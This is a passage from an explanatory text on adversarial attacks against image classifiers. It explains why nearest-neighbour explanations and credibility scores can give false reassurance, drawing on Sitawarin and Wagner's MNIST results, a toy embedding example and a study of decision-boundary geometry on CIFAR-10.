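This setting is easier than most real ones. The graph links the test images to one another, so the method can only assess images in a batch. The even split between altered and ordinary images also makes a detector's flags more reliable. If a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, 95% of its flags are correct when half the images are altered, but fewer than 2% are correct when only one image in 1,000 is altered.

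### When the neighbours support the wrong answer

A year after Papernot and McDaniel's paper, Sitawarin and Wagner provided the clearest evidence against relying on credibility. They altered MNIST digits so that the neighbours also tended to support the wrong label. On one set, the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fell from 98.8% to 17.4%, and with larger changes it fell to zero.

Rejecting every digit with a credibility below 0.1 would have caught most of these images but missed 28% of the first set and 43% of the more heavily altered set. The same threshold lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%, if rejected digits count as errors. Since the method had misclassified only 1.2% of the unaltered digits, it must have classified at least about 87% of the rejected ones correctly. Sitawarin and Wagner still found credibility a more robust warning than the network's own probabilities.

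In one of their examples, all the displayed neighbours of an unaltered 6 were 6s at each of four layers. After the alteration, the neighbours at the first layer were still mostly 6s, but nearly all of those at the last layer were 5s. A user shown only the last layer would see an output of "5" with a row of 5s to support it.

When the five nearest neighbours of an altered handwritten 6 are all 5s, they may describe the network accurately, since its last layer does represent the altered digit much like a 5. But they give false reassurance about the output, because both depend on the same embedding. If the embedding misrepresents the image, the neighbours will be wrong in the same way, so they can't serve as an independent check. A person can notice the mistake by comparing the 6 with the 5s, but most people couldn't do this with a chest X-ray or a gene variant.

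### Close neighbours and nearby boundaries

It may seem that a photograph surrounded by cats must be far from the boundary where the output changes to "dog". A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose that an input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the network computes the embedding

$$h(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,\;50x_2) .$$

The test input is $(0,0)$. The nearest training cats have embeddings of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the dogs are clustered around $(0,10)$, and the class boundary is where the embedding's second coordinate equals 5. The test input is 1 away from the nearest cats and about 10 away from the dogs. But raising $x_2$ by just over 0.1 changes the output to "dog", and raising it by 0.2 moves the embedding to $(0,10)$, where all the nearest neighbours are dogs. The test input is much closer to a change of class than to any training cat. Both lists of neighbours are correct,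 but neither shows how sensitive the network is to $x_2$.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close decision boundaries are to 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they looked for the direction in pixel space with the nearest boundary, then for further directions at right angles to those already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. In a normally trained network, the changes that reached the boundary were still hard to see after about 50 directions.

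Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so most random changes may still be harmless. But Paiton and colleagues also sampled directions between the ones they had found, and the boundary was usually close there too. They did not study neighbour explanations, and they measured distances in pixel space, not embedding space. Their results still show that a correctly classified photograph can be close to a boundary in many directions, which a list of same-class neighbours would not reveal.

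The distance to the boundaries depended more on how the researchers trained a network than on its architecture or accuracy. Training on adversarial images moved the boundaries farther away and, for most classes, increased the variety of other classes just across them. An analyst who sees a dog among a cat's neighbours therefore can't assume that "dog" is the class across the nearest boundary. To find out, the analyst has to change the photograph and run the network again.
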